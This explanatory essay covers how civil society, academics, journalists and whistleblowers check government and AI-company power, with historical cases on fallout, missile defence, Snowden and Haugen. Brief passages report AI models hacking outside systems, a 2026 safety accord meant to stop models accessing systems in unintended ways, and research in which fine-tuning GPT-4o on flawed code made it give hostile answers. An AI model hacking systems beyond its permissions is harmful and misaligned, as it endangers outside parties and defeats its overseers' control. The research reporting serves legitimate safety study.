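# Civil society, academia and the press as independent checks on AI power

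## Who checks AI companies and governments from outside, and what they depend on

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) describe their own safety work, and governments that buy, promote and regulate AI describe their own policies. An outside check is scrutiny of these accounts, and of what the company or government actually does, by people who neither belong to it nor take its orders. Nonprofit organisations, university researchers, journalists, whistleblowers and litigants do most of this work. An organisation or person that does it regularly is called a watchdog.

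Civil society groups, academics and journalists cannot order a company to withdraw a product or a ministry to cancel a contract. They can investigate, publish their findings and press those who do have such powers: courts, regulators, legislatures, and sometimes customers and investors. The cases that follow begin with scientists' tests of official claims about nuclear fallout and missile defence, and the disclosures of Edward Snowden and Frances Haugen. They then cover the exit agreements of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT; harm to chatbot users; technology that companies sell to police forces and armies; and OpenAI's change of corporate form. The remaining cases are lawsuits, bans and visa rules against researchers; the outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident; watchdogs' funding; the drafting of the European Union's AI code of practice; and scrutiny in China and Russia.

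### Five kinds of outsider

Whistleblowers are current or former insiders who disclose wrongdoing or danger to an authority or the public. An engineer who has read a company's internal test results does not have to infer them from the product's behaviour, an advantage nobody else on the list starts with. Whistleblowers are a borderline case of an outside check, since many still work for the organisation when they speak. Their disclosure becomes part of an outside check when someone beyond the organisation's control receives it and acts on it. Most can make such a disclosure only once, and only about what they saw in their own work.

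Journalists can promise a source anonymity, put an allegation to the company before printing it, and bring both the allegation and the reply to a large audience within days. They rarely have the means to test a technical claim themselves. University researchers do have the means, and their particular contribution is counter-expertise, in which independent specialists use technical analysis to test the claims of an official or corporate programme. A good study reports how often a system fails, using a method that others, including the company's own staff, can repeat. It may also take a year, by which time the company may have replaced the system.

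A small nonprofit can follow one subject for a decade, collect complaints from people who don't know each other, and attend the consultations that reporters skip.

Only litigants can force the other side to answer. In a US civil case that survives its early stages, each party must hand over relevant documents and make its people available to testify under oath. But litigants need standing, the legal right to bring that particular case, which usually means showing that the conduct injured them. Many cases also end in settlements that keep the documents out of public view.

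### Accountability, patrols and alarms

People use the word "accountability" for almost anything good in public life. It is still one of the most loosely used ideas in AI governance, according to *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications that run on large language models. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration writing about the European Union, placed it among the "golden concepts that no one can be against" and proposed a narrower sense. In this sense, an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a single journalist.

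Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of consequences. Bovens includes it, because without it an actor merely provides information and commits itself to nothing. Besides fines and prison sentences, he counts having to explain oneself in front of television cameras and the ruin of a public career, as happened to the former European commissioner Edith Cresson after allegations of nepotism. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. Ombudsmen and many audit offices can expose waste and recommend a remedy, but they rely on parliament to put pressure on the minister. Outsiders who scrutinise AI companies mostly rely on others in the same way, and have less formal authority than auditors.

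Openness alone is not enough for accountability. Bovens treats freedom of information as a prerequisite, since a forum needs facts, but a company can publish many documents without ever having to face questions about them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports that scholars who apply his scheme to algorithms reach the same conclusion, that transparency and explanation are necessary but not sufficient. In *LAAF*'s version of the scheme, accountability also requires standards by which the forum judges the actor.

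Forums with the power to punish have limited time, so they need a way to learn where to look. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways the US Congress oversees federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of agencies on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let third parties complain, and acts when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that a Congress that seldom patrols is acting on a rational preference for fire alarms, not neglecting its duty.

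Relying on outsiders to raise alarms appeals to lawmakers because outsiders do the searching, and lawmakers can spend their time on problems someone has already found. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that committees and their chairs can also use oversight to look good to interest groups and constituents, and that they often respond to alarms in this way. That political motive is also the weakness of this approach. According to the graduate students' summary in Wikisum's *Moe*, the political scientist Terry Moe objects that alarms lead Congress to act only against agencies already in the political spotlight.

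AI harms can also be hard for outsiders to detect. A person denied a loan may never learn that a model made the decision, and outsiders cannot raise an alarm about a danger that only the developer's staff have measured. Routine inspections can find such cases if a government pays for inspectors who understand the systems and gives them the right to enter companies' premises.

### Four steps from a finding to a change

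Scrutiny changes conduct when someone finds out what is happening, someone publishes it, and someone with the power to compel or punish then takes the matter up.

Suppose a state government buys an AI system to flag fraudulent claims for disability benefit. The seller says one flag in a hundred is wrong. In its first year the system flags 5,000 claims, so about 50 flags should be wrong. A legal-aid charity notices that many of its clients have lost their payments for no good reason and asks a university statistician to go through their files. She finds 80 people with plainly valid claims, well above the expected 50, so the seller's figure is too low. Her sample can't give the true error rate, because people whom the system flagged correctly have little reason to call a charity. A newspaper prints the result, and the seller replies, with some justification, that the charity sees only the worst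 cases. A committee of the state legislature then issues a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents, and obtains the system's full records, which show 600 wrong flags. After that, the state requires an official to review each case before it cuts off payments.

The outsiders in this case had enough evidence to refute a claim, but establishing the truth required someone who could compel the seller to cooperate. If the committee had ignored the newspaper, the finding would have remained one side of a dispute between a charity and a company.

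Sometimes publication alone is enough. The seller might have corrected the system the next morning for fear of losing other customers, which is an informal consequence in Bovens's terms. Changes can also be reversed. The state could quietly return to automatic cut-offs a year later, when no reporter is looking, so it matters whether a success lasts.

### Access, money and legal safety

The charity and the statistician needed files, salaries and some confidence that nobody would ruin them for speaking out, all of which other people can withhold.

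Outside checks depend most obviously on access to information. The statistician had client files but not the system's records. Outsiders who study a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, often have less. They can question the product, but they cannot see the training data, the internal tests or the records of what the model did inside the company. Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or investigate its incidents, see more, usually because the developer lets them in. The developer can also narrow that access, attach conditions to it or end it. Companies often have sound reasons for caution, such as users' privacy, trade secrets and the risk that someone steals the model, so an outsider who is refused access can seldom tell whether the company is being careful or hiding something.

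Foundations, members, readers, universities, governments and sometimes AI companies pay for this scrutiny. Even a donor that attaches no conditions can gradually influence it, because an organisation hoping for another grant may start to avoid subjects the donor might dislike. A company under criticism can also fairly ask who funds its critics, since the money may come from a competitor or a donor with a grudge. A watchdog that won't disclose its funders makes its findings less credible.

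Watchdogs depend on legal safety, and individuals are hurt most when they lack it. The statistician may have broken the seller's terms of use if she tested the system directly. An employee who passes on documents can lose a job and face a claim for breach of contract, and a foreign researcher may worry about a visa. A lawsuit can deter critics even if it fails, because the defendant has to pay for lawyers from the first day. Still, accusers are sometimes wrong, and the same laws protect people from false accusations and firms from theft. Watchdogs need a reasonable way to know in advance which acts are safe.

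These dependencies affect one another. A lawsuit drains a small organisation's money, though a grant can pay for its defence. When a company denies researchers access, the public has to rely more on leaks from staff, who face the greatest legal risk.

### Governments with a stake in the outcome

Only governments and their courts can issue subpoenas, impose fines or change the law, so outsiders depend on them to act on findings. But governments also buy AI, promote it and use it to compete with each other, which gives them reasons to ignore bad news.

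AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 the US president, Donald Trump, unveiled America.gov, an AI chatbot that helps people use federal services. The secretary of state said Americans might soon be able to apply for a first passport through it. Trump described AI as a race with China that has a winner, a loser and no "second place", and promised never to "stifle" the technology. His administration has an economic reason for that promise, since AP credits investment in data centres with speeding up growth and lifting the stock market. Trump also has a personal reason. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

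Other governments describe AI in similar terms. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, posted on the Lithuanian government's website, calls AI "a transformative force for our long-term prosperity". The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, on the Japanese foreign ministry's website, calls for an approach that "promotes entrepreneurship and innovation". Companies also support government programmes. The White House's *Major Organizations Commit to Supporting AI Education* (2025) lists a $1 billion pledge from Google for education and job training, under a policy that aims for US "global dominance" in AI.

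A government with a stake in AI can still be useful in overseeing it, because it wants the products it buys to work. A state that runs its passport service on a chatbot, for example, suffers when the chatbot fails. But the stake does affect how the government prefers to act. One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from the same day in September. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI.) Trump signed the accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Basu describes the one-page text as a formal version of industry self-regulation, and as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

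The accord's signatories promise four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to make sure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team is to check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess them again. An independent committee of the company's board is to receive both reports and make sure that problems are fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor chosen by the government and no single testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open turning the steps into law later.

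The accord has some merit because six competitors publicly accepted the same list, which gives critics something to hold them to. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called their agreement "a significant positive step", and Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that the accord balances regulation against the latitude needed for innovation, including in safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has called for slower development, signed the accord but described it to reporters as only "a start".

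Critics object that companies face no consequences for breaking their word. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told AP that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race among developers would reduce the harm. In Truthout's *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary “Self-Policing” Accord* (2026), Maurice Mitchell of the Working Families Party said that the public cannot trust the industry to regulate itself. AP also noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps, or had promised to.

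The administration's AI task force adopted a charter on 15 October, with 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI, and ordered a report from the president's science advisers on the risks (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December officials met the accord's signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026, a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum internal standards for their controls. They also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. The accord was still "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted the next day in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

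Bovens accepts that an actor can take an obligation upon itself, and he gives voluntary audits as an example, so being voluntary does not disqualify the accord under his definition. The accord has an actor and a forum of sorts, the board committee, which could in principle dismiss an executive. But the companies write the standards, choose and pay the auditor, and decide what the auditor may see. Although the accord may make them more careful, its four layers include no duty to show the results to the public, to Congress or to a regulator, so it does not make them answerable to anyone outside.

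Outside scrutiny continued through other channels, including the press. Basu recounts that while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was giving a keynote speech on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

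## Scientists who tested official claims about nuclear fallout and missile defence

Between the late 1950s and the early 1990s, US scientists repeatedly checked what officials told the public about nuclear weapons. The weapon designs were secret, but university scientists could work out for themselves how strontium, missiles in flight and shock waves in rock behave.

### Strontium-90 in children's teeth

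Open-air nuclear explosions scatter strontium-90, a radioactive isotope that the body takes up much as it does calcium. It falls on pasture, passes into cows' milk and settles in children's growing bones and teeth. From 1953 the US government measured it in the bones of dead people, in a programme it kept secret until 1956. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, also found that levels in soil and food rose every year, but parents couldn't tell from those figures how much their own children had absorbed.

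In December 1958 the Committee for Nuclear Information, a St. Louis group of scientists, doctors, dentists and other residents, started collecting baby teeth shed by local children. A tooth keeps the strontium it absorbs while forming, so the strontium in a tooth shed at age seven reflects what the child, or the pregnant mother, ate and drank years before. The group's booklet *Baby Tooth Survey* called the teeth "an irreplaceable source of scientific information".

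Louise Reiss, a physician, directed the tooth collection. Volunteers left forms in schools, libraries and drugstores, and gathered almost 15,000 teeth in the first year and almost 300,000 by 1970, when the survey ended, according to the Becker Medical Library. The Public Health Service, a federal agency, helped pay for this check on another part of the federal government. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, it awarded several large grants in 1959 for a laboratory at Washington University, where steel from a First World War battleship shielded the Geiger counter from stray radiation.

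Reiss reported on 20,439 teeth from 1959 and 1960 in *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, a paper in *Science*. She found that teeth and bones that develop in the same surroundings take up strontium-90 and calcium in the same ratio, so a shed tooth could replace a bone sample, which nobody could take from a healthy child. The survey later found that the average St. Louis child born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*.

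People in St. Louis credit the survey with the treaty of August 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. St. Louis Public Radio's *Baby teeth from the '50s still helping medicine* (2008) even claims that rising strontium-90 in the teeth, together with a rise in childhood cancers, convinced President Kennedy to sign. The dates make this hard to accept in full. Children born in 1963 did not begin to lose their teeth until about 1969, so nobody knew the fifty-fold figure when Kennedy signed, and most of the 300,000 teeth arrived later too. The Senate did hear earlier results from Eric Reiss, Louise's husband and also a physician, who testified for the treaty. Diplomacy had been moving toward a ban for years. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) traces the treaty in part to a pause in testing that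 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev began in 1958 and President Eisenhower joined.

The teeth were evidence of exposure to fallout, but they could not show how many children would fall ill. They also gave no information about tests that released no fallout. Both superpowers moved their testing underground, and *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) counts about 220 American and about 278 Soviet underground explosions from 1976 to 1990.

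### Decoys, suburbs and the 1972 treaty

Missile defence was harder for outsiders to judge, because the government had not yet built the system it was describing. The Defense Science Board's *Report of the Task Force on Ballistic Missile Defense* (1966), by a group of Pentagon advisers, identified a need to deploy anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads. A year later the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced Sentinel, a "thin" ABM system meant mainly to stop the few missiles that China might soon have. He rejected a "thick" defence of cities against the Soviet Union as unfeasible at any price.

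Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate at Cornell who had helped develop the atomic bomb, had opposed ABMs for years as a government adviser. After the Sentinel decision, he got the Defense Department's permission to use some formerly secret material and gave a public talk. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, spoke at the same symposium. The publisher of *Scientific American* was in the audience, and in March 1968 his magazine printed a joint article by Bethe and Garwin.

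They argued mainly that an attacker could defeat the defence cheaply. Sentinel relied mostly on Spartan, a long-range interceptor that worked in space. Because space has no air to slow things down, a light balloon coasts along the same path as a heavy warhead, and a metal coating can make the two look alike on radar. If an attacker launches 20 missiles, each with one warhead and nine balloons, the defender has to fire at 200 objects or guess which ones are warheads. The attacker can also scatter short wires that fill the radar with false echoes, or set off a nuclear explosion high up to blind the radar for a time. Balloons fall behind once they reach the atmosphere, and a second interceptor, Sprint, was fast enough to be launched after that, but an interceptor launched so late can defend only a small area.

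Bethe criticised the system but, according to Time's *The ABM*, told senators that its components were "well designed" and accepted Sprints as a defence for Minuteman, the US force of long-range missiles in silos. He and Garwin also argued that defences encourage the other side to build more missiles. Moscow's own primitive ABM system, with fewer than 100 interceptors, had already given the Pentagon a reason to develop thousands of additional warheads. Supporters of ABMs replied that the Soviet build-up called for some response and that engineers would solve the technical problems once the country had committed itself.

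The article probably did the most to turn scientists against ABMs, according to *Stopping Sentinel*, a sympathetic book chapter from the 1970s. The public turned against Sentinel when the Army chose its sites. Spartan had a range of some 400 miles, so no base had to be close to a city, yet eight of the first ten areas were. Newell Mack, a graduate student of biophysics in Seattle, wrote to newspapers and city officials to learn the exact locations. He suspected that the Pentagon wanted to keep open the option of the thick defence that McNamara had ruled out. In December 1968 John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, conceded at a public briefing near Chicago that Sentinel might "thicken".

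That briefing was one of many that physicists from Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre outside Chicago, attended or answered. One of them, John Erskine, had read about the local site in his community newspaper. He and his colleagues spent two weeks preparing, telephoned the Sentinel command with questions, and then went to the press. When an Army colonel refused "for security reasons" to say how far from Chicago the missiles could be, they told reporters that the distance could be worked out from Spartan's published range. When a general insisted that an accidental nuclear explosion could not happen, they quoted the government's own weapons handbook, according to which one could. In Seattle, Edward Stern, a physicist with a security clearance, attended a classified briefing and reported, without giving details, that the scientists' arguments were right.

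Accidental explosions were a weak point in the campaign's case, since the risk was remote and most of the scientists worried far more about the arms race. They answered that an accident might be as likely as a missile attack on Chicago, and that the people who had to live with the risk should have a say. Members of the Argonne group gave up holiday time and each spent hundreds of dollars on travel and telephone bills.

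The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, halted work on Sentinel in February 1969. Two weeks later President Nixon moved the missiles away from the cities, renamed the system Safeguard and assigned it to protect Minuteman silos. The suburbs no longer faced having missiles nearby, so the physicists had to win on the technical merits. At first they lost: the Senate approved two sites in 1969 on the vice president's tie-breaking vote. A year later the administration asked for much more, before anyone had answered the earlier criticisms, and the Senate's armed services committee refused four sites meant for defence against China. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to a limit of 200 ABMs at two sites. Laird told Congress that he had accepted the limit because he no longer believed Congress would ever authorise the full system. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew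 in 2002.

### Software that nobody could rehearse

President Reagan reopened the question in March 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for space-based defences that would make Soviet missiles "impotent and obsolete". Critics nicknamed it Star Wars. Bethe and Garwin returned to the subject with two co-authors in 1984. Their paper, *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, argued that SDI would probably never protect the whole nation and would greatly expand the arms race.

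A new objection came from computing. The SDI office had asked a panel of specialists what computing problems such a defence would have to solve. David Parnas, a software engineer who had helped write the battle program for a Navy bomber, resigned from the panel in 1985 and submitted a set of essays with his resignation. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) stated that his conclusions did not rest on political judgements. He also told The New York Times (1985) that he had no "objections to weapons development in general", and he remained a Navy consultant.

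He argued that a bridge with a slightly weak beam usually still stands, but one wrong instruction can make a whole program fail, and large programs always contain wrong instructions. Engineers find these errors by using the program under real conditions, then repair it and use it again. A missile defence would face real conditions only once, in a nuclear war, and the battle would be over before anyone could repair the software. Its programmers would have to guess how enemy warheads and decoys would behave, while the enemy tried to make those guesses wrong. Even if the software worked, nobody could have good grounds to trust it beforehand. *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (Lin, 1985) also concluded that reliable software for missile defence might be impossible.

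Defenders of SDI objected that Parnas had overstated the theory. *Computing for SDI*, an informal note from July 1985, points out that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. Others cited the space programme, where software errors had caused far fewer failures than faulty hardware. Neither reply fully answers Parnas's argument. A mathematical proof shows that a program does what its specification requires, but the specification for SDI would itself depend on guesses about the enemy. Spacecraft engineers do not face an opponent who studies the software's assumptions.

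The computing panel gave a better answer at the end of 1985. It conceded that the designs then being discussed, which relied on tight central coordination, would be very hard to build and test. It recommended battle stations that could fight largely on their own, so that engineers could test each one separately and one failure would not spread. It judged the software feasible if the system was designed this way. Parnas was not persuaded, because even separate stations would face a real attack for the first time in a war.

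The American Physical Society, the country's main association of physicists, examined the lasers and particle beams proposed for SDI. Its study group, which had access to classified information, published its report in 1987 after a government security review. The group estimated that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality, and that it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to learn whether such weapons could work.

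None of this ended SDI, which continued under Reagan and his successor. An estimate that a technology needs ten more years of research can also be used to argue for funding that research. Von Hippel and colleagues note that the Trump administration has since revived the proposal to put interceptors in orbit. Similar analysis may have had more influence in Moscow, where a committee of Soviet scientists advised against copying SDI and recommended cheap countermeasures instead.

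### Seismometers around the test sites

The committee's founder, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, also wanted to end nuclear testing. The dispute over a test ban was about whether one country could detect another's underground explosions. American opponents of a ban claimed that the Soviet Union could set off a bomb in a huge cavern and reduce its seismic signal by a factor of 300, a figure that von Hippel and colleagues call exaggerated. The Reagan administration also called the Soviet Union a "likely" violator of a 1974 treaty that limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb.

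That accusation depended on a formula. Seismologists turn the measured magnitude of an explosion, M, into its yield in kilotons, q, with

M = A + B log q + correction

where A and B come from past explosions of known size. Because magnitude grows only with the logarithm of the yield, a small mistake in the correction produces a large mistake in the yield. The United States based its constants on tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. Waves from the Soviet site in Kazakhstan travel through rock that absorbs less, so an equal bomb there looks bigger. US officials had known of the problem since 1965, when an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska came out as 300 kilotons on the Nevada formula. Van der Vink and Paine found that, with the best correction, the Soviet tests all fell within the scatter one would expect from explosions at or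 below the limit. Paine worked for a group that campaigned against testing, but anyone can check the Alaskan result against the yield that the government announced.

His employer, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a US environmental group, decided to settle the matter with instruments. Thomas Cochran, its senior scientist, proposed joint seismic stations around the main test site in each country. Velikhov had told a conference in 1985 that such a project needed nobody's permission, but he spent a weekend getting his government's approval before he signed the agreement in May 1986. On 9 July a team from three US universities set up the first of three stations in Kazakhstan (Berger, Brune and colleagues, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, 1987). Workers drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep into granite to keep the instruments away from surface noise. The instruments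 recorded higher frequencies than earthquake studies normally use, which helps to tell explosions from earthquakes. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) said the group expected to detect explosions at the test site as small as a few tons.

The first year cost an estimated $2.4 million, most of it from foundations. The US government was not officially involved, and the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that NRDC readily admitted it aimed to press Reagan into negotiating a ban. The government would let Soviet seismologists visit the Nevada sites only if they first watched a US nuclear test and a demonstration of the American method for measuring yields. They did not come until 1988. By then the US Air Force valued the stations enough to take over the programme and pay for it, according to Cochran's curriculum vitae (2024).

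In August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests, but negotiators dropped the measure in talks with the Senate. Congress did not impose a pause until 1992. The talks that followed produced a full test ban treaty in 1996, which has not entered into force because nine states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. All nuclear-armed countries except North Korea have kept to it since 1998. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that verification was never the main obstacle, and that successive US administrations wanted to go on testing. On that reading, the seismologists removed an official excuse for testing, but the policy continued for six more years. In Kazakhstan, as in the Chicago suburbs, local people played a large part. After two tests leaked radioactive material in 1989, a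 popular movement demanded the site's closure, and it closed in 1991.

Velikhov's openness also allowed outsiders to test American claims about Soviet missile defence. The Pentagon had described a site in Kazakhstan as part of a secret Soviet counterpart to SDI, but US visitors found only low-powered lasers there. Outsiders could also correct the Soviet side. Moscow showed members of Congress a large radar in Siberia in 1987, eventually admitted that it broke the 1972 treaty, and began to tear it down.

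### Doing the same for frontier AI

Officials could not keep this evidence secret, because fallout gets into everyone's milk and seismic waves cross borders. Other evidence was restricted, and scientists could examine it only if a government gave them access, as the Pentagon did for Bethe with secret material and the Soviet Union did for the seismologists. It also helped that Bethe and Parnas could lose an advisory role and still have a university post.

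Garwin and Bethe could calculate the path of a balloon, but researchers who study frontier AI have no public theory that lets them calculate what a large model will do. They have to experiment on the models themselves, and companies own nearly all the leading ones. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported in 2025 that industry had produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023. Few university groups can afford to train a comparable model, which would let them study how training produces dangerous behaviour.

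Outside researchers can still test a product that is on sale, as university teams did in their audits of commercial face recognition. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, from several nonprofits and universities, used OpenAI's paid customisation service to train its GPT-4o model further on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The altered model then gave hostile or harmful answers about a fifth of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The experiment did not need a large computing budget, but it depended on a service that OpenAI can withdraw. When OpenAI's own researchers looked for the cause that June, they could examine the model's internal workings, which the outsiders could not.

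Criticism like Parnas's requires knowledge of how engineers come to trust a system, but no computing power. The seismic stations are harder to copy for AI. In July 2026, von Hippel and colleagues advised younger scientists that demonstrations and visits to key facilities attract far more attention from governments than papers do. A visit to an AI developer needs the developer's consent or a government willing to compel access, and the outsiders who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident worked under terms the company set.

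## What Edward Snowden and Frances Haugen changed, and what it cost them

Scientists could measure fallout, but outsiders had no comparable way to learn that the US government was storing the phone records of millions of Americans, or what Facebook's researchers had learned about teenage girls on Instagram. Two insiders made these facts public by giving documents to reporters. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, came forward in 2013. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), did so in 2021.

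### The order to Verizon

At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper replied. Wyden sat on the intelligence committee and knew this was false, but secrecy rules stopped him from saying so. On 5 June The Guardian published a secret court order that required part of Verizon, a telephone company, to give the NSA the records of all its customers' calls every day.

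The records, called metadata, listed which number had called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years. An analyst who suspected a number could look up its contacts, then their contacts, and then the contacts of those. If every phone has 75 contacts, three steps lead to 75 × 75 × 75, or about 420,000 phones. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001, which allowed it to obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Its lawyers argued that the whole collection was relevant because nobody could know in advance which records an analyst would need.

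Snowden gave his files to a few journalists, among them Glenn Greenwald, Laura Poitras and Barton Gellman, rather than posting them online, and asked them to judge what the public needed to know. The reporters took their stories to officials before publication. The Washington Post at first printed only a few of the 41 slides it had on PRISM, a programme that collected messages from internet companies such as Google and Facebook. In London the government threatened The Guardian with legal action, and in July the paper's staff destroyed the computers that held the files while technicians from GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, watched. The paper continued reporting from New York, where the US constitution makes it very hard for a government to block a story in advance.

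### An oversight board, two courts and Congress

The American Civil Liberties Union, a legal advocacy group, sued on 11 June, according to its account of the case. That February, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to another surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had collected their communications. The ACLU was a Verizon customer, so the published order gave it the proof of standing that those plaintiffs had lacked.

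The *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) came from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal agency whose members could read the classified files. Three of the five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. They found no case involving a terrorist threat to the United States in which the programme had made a "concrete difference" to the investigation. The two dissenters thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable, and more than a dozen judges of the secret surveillance court had approved it. The White House rejected the majority's findings (Dice, 2014), though President Obama had promised days earlier to end the programme in its existing form.

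The federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit (2015), ruled for the ACLU in May. Its three judges unanimously held that Section 215 did not authorise bulk collection, and The Intercept (2015) quoted them calling the government's argument "unprecedented and unwarranted". They left the constitutional question open and did not order the NSA to stop. But Section 215 was due to expire within weeks, and Congress let it lapse on 1 June. The next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with the phone companies. The NSA now needed a court's approval to request records of calls within two steps of a particular suspect.

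Even this narrower programme collected 151 million call records in 2016. The NSA deleted several years of records in 2018, after finding that companies had sent data it had no right to receive, and later shut the programme down. Congress let the authority expire in March 2020. The oversight board found that the programme had cost about $100 million and twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

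In September 2020 a second appeals court, in San Francisco, ruled that the original programme's bulk collection of phone records had broken surveillance law and might have been unconstitutional. The case involved four Somali immigrants convicted of sending money to the militant group al-Shabaab, a prosecution that officials had held up as the programme's success. The court found that officials' public claims about the programme's role in the case were inconsistent with the classified record. The judges upheld the convictions because they decided that the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial.

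Snowden's disclosure ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and that change has lasted. PRISM continues to operate under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows the NSA to target foreigners abroad without individual warrants and, in doing so, to collect the messages Americans exchange with them. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018 and 2024, and the number of targets rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 268,000 in 2023.

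Companies changed more than Congress did. After the Post reported that the NSA was tapping the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres, both companies encrypted that traffic. Apple made encryption the default for iPhone data in 2014, and WhatsApp extended end-to-end encryption, which even the company cannot read, to all its users in 2016. The companies probably acted at least as much from fear of losing foreign customers as from principle. Clapper estimated in 2016 that Snowden had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by seven years, which he regretted.

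### Exile, and the case against Snowden

In June 2013 prosecutors charged Snowden with theft of government property and two offences under the Espionage Act of 1917, each with a maximum sentence of ten years. The Espionage Act charges depend on whether he deliberately gave protected information to people not entitled to it. A defendant may not argue that the public benefited or that the programme was illegal. In 1973 a judge cut off Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War, when he tried to tell the jury why he had copied it.

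The State Department cancelled Snowden's passport, and he got no further than Moscow after leaving Hong Kong. He has lived in Russia since and became a citizen in 2022. The US government also sued him over his memoir because he had not submitted it for security review, and won more than $5 million of the proceeds.

Security officials objected more to the rest of the files than to the debate about phone records. In 2016 the House intelligence committee reported that most of the documents Snowden took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy and concerned military and intelligence programmes of interest to foreign adversaries. Its members also said he had not used the official channels for complaints. He told a Hong Kong newspaper about NSA hacking of computers in China, a disclosure that is hard to defend as protecting Americans' rights. Officials say the leaks led terrorists and foreign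 governments to change how they communicate, but they keep most of the evidence secret, so outsiders cannot assess the claim.

The argument that Snowden should have used official channels is weaker. As a contractor, he had less legal protection than a federal employee, and the people those channels led to already knew about the programme. The intelligence committees had received briefings on it, and the secret court had renewed it every few months.

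### Haugen's lawyers and the slides about Instagram

Haugen photographed tens of thousands of pages on Facebook's internal message system, which most employees could read, and left the company in May 2021. Lawyers from Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit that gives insiders free legal advice, filed at least eight complaints for her with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. Federal law protects people who report securities violations to the SEC, even if they have signed confidentiality agreements, but no similar law covered reports about harm to teenagers. The complaints therefore alleged that Facebook had misled its investors about what its research showed. Three years later the SEC had announced no case based on them.

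Haugen also gave the documents to Congress and to The Wall Street Journal, which began publishing a series on them in September 2021. One slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had body image issues, and that for eleven other problems, such as loneliness, more of the teenagers who struggled with them said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Within two weeks of the first article, Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. Forty-four attorneys general had already demanded this in May, so the articles added to existing pressure. The company never launched the product.

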